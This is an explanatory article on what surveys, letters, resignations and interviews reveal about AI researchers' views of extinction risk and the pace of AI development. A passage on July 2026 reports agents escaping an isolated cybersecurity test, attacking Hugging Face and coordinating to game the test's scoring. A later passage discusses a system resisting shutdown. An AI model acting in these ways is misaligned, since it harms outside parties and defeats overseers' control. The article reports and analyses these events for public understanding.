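Gizmodo wrote that the 2023 survey found "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity." This combines two versions of the question. The 5% came from the general version, while the version about control had a median of 10%. Grace admits that her group's results are also easily shortened to "risk of extinction", which can mislead.

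News reports can present one researcher's opinion as the view of a group. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% "within the next decade". The opening summary of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says that safety researchers at Anthropic estimate a chance of more than 10% "this decade". It attributes Hubinger's estimate to a group and combines it with Coxon's deadline, which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

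Sometimes an accurate survey number is used to answer a question the survey didn't ask. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article says that AI probably won't kill us all but that the chances are still worrying. As evidence, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's question about the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population, an event that up to 90% of people could survive.

Academic writers also cite the survey selectively. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI. Six of them gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who know the survey only through citations will think researchers expect full automation decades sooner than half of the survey's evidence implies.

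Even a careful institution can get the survey's definitions wrong. In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues give both dates, but they say the later one requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's instructions were to "Think feasibility, not adoption." Their explanation makes the gap between the dates look like the time businesses need to adopt new technology, when it is really an unexplained inconsistency in the answers. The report discloses that language models did most of the drafting and that people checked the facts.

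## What do researchers want done, and what have they done themselves?

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but they are evenly split on whether AI should advance faster or slower. Few have acted publicly on their worries, though more than 1,100 AI lab employees signed a letter about the pace of development in July 2026.

### The pace they would choose

In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research, according to Portfolio. When asked which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace, and 34% a slower pace.

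These preferences are a second measure of concern. People usually know what they want, whereas giving a probability of extinction means guessing about something that has never happened. But it's easy to want more safety research when you don't have to say which other research should lose funding. "Safety" can also mean anything from preventing an AI takeover to making a medical chatbot more reliable. In 2023, respondents generally didn't think working on the alignment problem now was more valuable than other AI research, so many of the 72% may have had more ordinary kinds of safety in mind.

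The split over pace was much the same a year earlier. In 2023, about 35% of respondents wanted faster progress, about 35% wanted slower progress and 27% preferred the current pace, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*. That year, 15.6% wanted "much faster" progress and 5% wanted "much slower". By the end of 2024 the "much slower" group had grown to 9%, though the total for slower progress had hardly changed. If 400 people answered the question each time, that rise would be just outside the margin of error. So the people who wanted AI to slow down may have come to want it more strongly.

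Some respondents must have seen a serious risk without wanting AI to slow down. In 2024, 51% put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and only 34% wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in the first group, that leaves 17% who gave at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster and preferred the current pace or a faster one. (This assumes that the people who answered each question had a similar mix of opinions.)

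Someone can consistently hold both views, because the best pace depends on how much the pace changes the risk. Suppose Nadia puts the risk at 10% whether AI advances quickly or slowly. She thinks slowing down would only delay new medicines, so she prefers faster progress. Omar puts the risk at 2% at the current pace and 1% at a slower one, so he wants AI to slow down even though he is much less worried than Nadia.

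There are several reasons why a worried researcher might doubt that slowing down would help:

- If the careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead.
- Computing power may keep getting cheaper during a slowdown, so progress could come in a sudden jump afterwards.
- Safety researchers may learn more from systems that are close to the dangerous ones than from today's.

"AI progress" also covers the whole field. A researcher might want faster progress in AI that reads X-rays and slower progress in agents that run unsupervised, but can give only one answer for both.

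### Should anyone be trying to build AGI?

For a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025) convened 24 experienced researchers and surveyed its wider community. The panel included Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell, who had argued in 2016 over what AAAI's Fellows believed. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

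In the survey, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. This is only a weak sign of fear, because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance, and a researcher who thinks AGI is a distraction from useful work would choose the same answer as one who thinks it is dangerous.

The survey also included a question on whether AGI research should stop until such systems can be fully controlled. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a notable minority supported a halt, while most respondents either opposed one or thought nobody could enforce it. People who consider a halt unenforceable may still be very worried. The condition is also very hard to meet, since engineers don't have full control of most complex technologies, so a halt on those terms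 could last forever.

Many respondents may also have seen no urgent need to halt AGI research because they didn't expect it to succeed soon. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches wouldn't be enough to produce AGI.

Respondents were keener to see action on ethics and safety. About 72% chose technical research as a key strategy for making AI safer, 74% chose education and 61% chose regulation. However, probably only about 160 people answered this part of the survey, since most of its percentages are multiples of 1/160. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and two-thirds of this group said ethics and safety were relevant or very relevant to their own research, so the 61% is a poor guide to support for regulation in the wider field. Even in this group, the most common concerns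 were misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%).

### A small poll after a difficult summer

AI Impacts' latest data predate the incidents of July 2026, in which labs' agents reached external systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and game it.

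In the attack, autonomous systems harmed outsiders for a goal as mundane as a good test score. It wasn't a loss of control by the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control. But a researcher who considered such harm far-fetched in December 2024 might answer differently now.

A more recent Cybernews poll, from October 2026, surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech reports that almost 40% of them thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced AI systems. Sandle reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping, in what appears to be the same poll. If so, more than a tenth of respondents wanted development to stop.

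With so few respondents, the figure of almost 40% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. That range includes the 34% who preferred slower progress in the AI Impacts survey, so the poll doesn't show that support for slowing down has grown. The combined figure for slowing or stopping is harder to explain by chance, but Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. Cybernews is also a commercial publisher that benefits from striking results, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part in its online poll.

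The poll also asked when AI would be capable of recursive self-improvement with little human involvement. About 26% thought AI could already do this, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 3% thought it would never happen. Those 26% may have read the question loosely, since by Anthropic's own ratings people were still involved in all of its AI research in August 2026.

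Even after that summer, more respondents were optimistic than pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Nearly half (48.5%) expected it to be fairly or very good, while 19.4% expected it to be somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

### A letter, a resignation and twelve interviews

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is mainly about AI that develops AI. The signatories see a real risk that progress "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They write that society may need the option to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

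An option to buy time is much less than a pause, so someone who wants AI to advance quickly this year could still sign the letter as a precaution. Its signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, who have more influence than almost anyone over the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

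Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this isn't enough. He told Reuters that companies overestimate how much the problem is one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own. The letter's supporters could reply that a company that stops alone loses its influence over the others. Whether Irving is right depends mostly on how quickly competitors would catch up and how careful they would be, and worried researchers disagree about both.

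Jacob Coxon made his objection by leaving. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) dates his resignation to 8 September 2026 and reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He also wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger," according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

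Other researchers soon supported his warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes one who thinks there is a real chance that people will very soon lose control of AI, permanently and with catastrophic results. This addresses loss of control more directly than any answer to the AI Impacts questions, but it is one person's view, without a numerical estimate.

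Palisade Research's interviews with 12 current and former lab employees followed Coxon's resignation. Palisade says it broadly agrees with him and that its sample isn't representative. It had recorded 22 interviews and so far published 12. Only one of the 12 interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because a lab pays her salary.

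The interviews are more useful for people's reasons than for their numbers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, calling the risk of extinction "ridiculously high". But he stays because he thinks his work directly reduces that risk, and says he would leave if he didn't think so. Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight.

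### Researchers who reject the alarm

Yann LeCun and Eric Xing are among the best-known machine-learning researchers who reject the alarm about losing control of AI. LeCun, who was already playing down the danger in 2015, argues that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and isn't a by-product of intelligence. He thinks an AI system pursues whatever objectives its designers give it, and those can include limits on its behaviour.

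The usual reply is instrumental convergence, which AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety summarises. Even without a drive to dominate, a system might resist being switched off because it couldn't then finish its task. LeCun's position then depends on whether designers can specify the right limits, which is the problem Russell worries about. Most researchers seem to be between LeCun and Russell, since respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey mostly took the alignment problem seriously but tended to doubt that AI systems would seek power.

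LeCun also argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because text teaches a system too little about the physical world. The AAAI report makes a similar argument in its chapter on robots and other AI with physical bodies. It says a system can't learn to make decisions and act for itself just by reading text or watching video. If that is right, the most extreme scenarios are further away than the labs believe. This argument is less reassuring about ordinary agents, because OpenAI's agents were able to attack an outside company without a body or human-level intelligence.

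Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT who chaired the AAAI chapter on how people perceive AI, told Gizmodo that much of the public discussion takes the hype at face value. Of the AAAI respondents who answered his chapter's questions, 79% thought that public perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality. On Brooks's view, both alarm and excitement come from believing that AI can do more than it can. But Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems, and that perceptions lag a year or two behind the technology. Both spoke in 2025, and progress over the following year fits Kautz's view better.

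Other critics are more concerned with the effects of the warnings than with whether the danger is real. In 2023, thousands of researchers signed open letters comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war or calling for a pause in AI research. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called one of the letters "openly regulatory interference", and many of her colleagues were also angry. Some critics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem important and draw attention away from harm they are already causing. According to the AAAI chapter, though, it isn't obvious how a company benefits from telling people that its technology will end humanity.

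Critics quoted by Scientific American want more attention to discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, and some would regulate AI more strictly than many who signed the letters would. These critics would wrongly appear unworried about AI in a survey that asked only about extinction.

### Why signatures can't be turned into a share of the field

A letter's organisers count the people who signed it. To work out how many people agreed with it, we would also need to know how many could have signed and how likely those who agreed were to do so:

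signatures = people eligible × share who agree × share of those who sign

The 1,100 signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are consistent with either a small minority or a clear majority of lab employees agreeing with it. If 15,000 employees could have signed, and everyone who agreed did, then about 7% agreed. If only one in eight of those who agreed signed, because the rest never saw the letter or didn't want their employer to see their name on it, then about 59% agreed. Employees may also include lawyers and salespeople, and those who are researchers aren't typical of the field.

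Refusing to sign doesn't show that someone is unworried, either. Bryson objected to the purpose of the 2023 letter, and Irving might object to one that treats coordination between companies as essential. The AAAI report gives another reason for silence. Interest in AI and funding for it collapsed several times after researchers had promised too much, which taught them to avoid speculating about the future. An academic who privately puts the risk at 20% may still consider it unprofessional to say so in public.

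People give up a lot when they resign, so resignations are good evidence that they mean what they say, but poor evidence of how many others agree. Nanda and Ladish are both worried about AI, but Nanda stayed at a lab and Ladish left, because of what each thinks he can achieve. A count of resignations would include only Ladish. It would also leave out university researchers, who have no frontier lab to resign from, and people who aren't worried, who have no reason to resign in protest.

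The public shows a similar gap between belief and behaviour. SmarterArticles describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in which 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Counting the people who had stopped using AI would greatly underestimate how many fear it.
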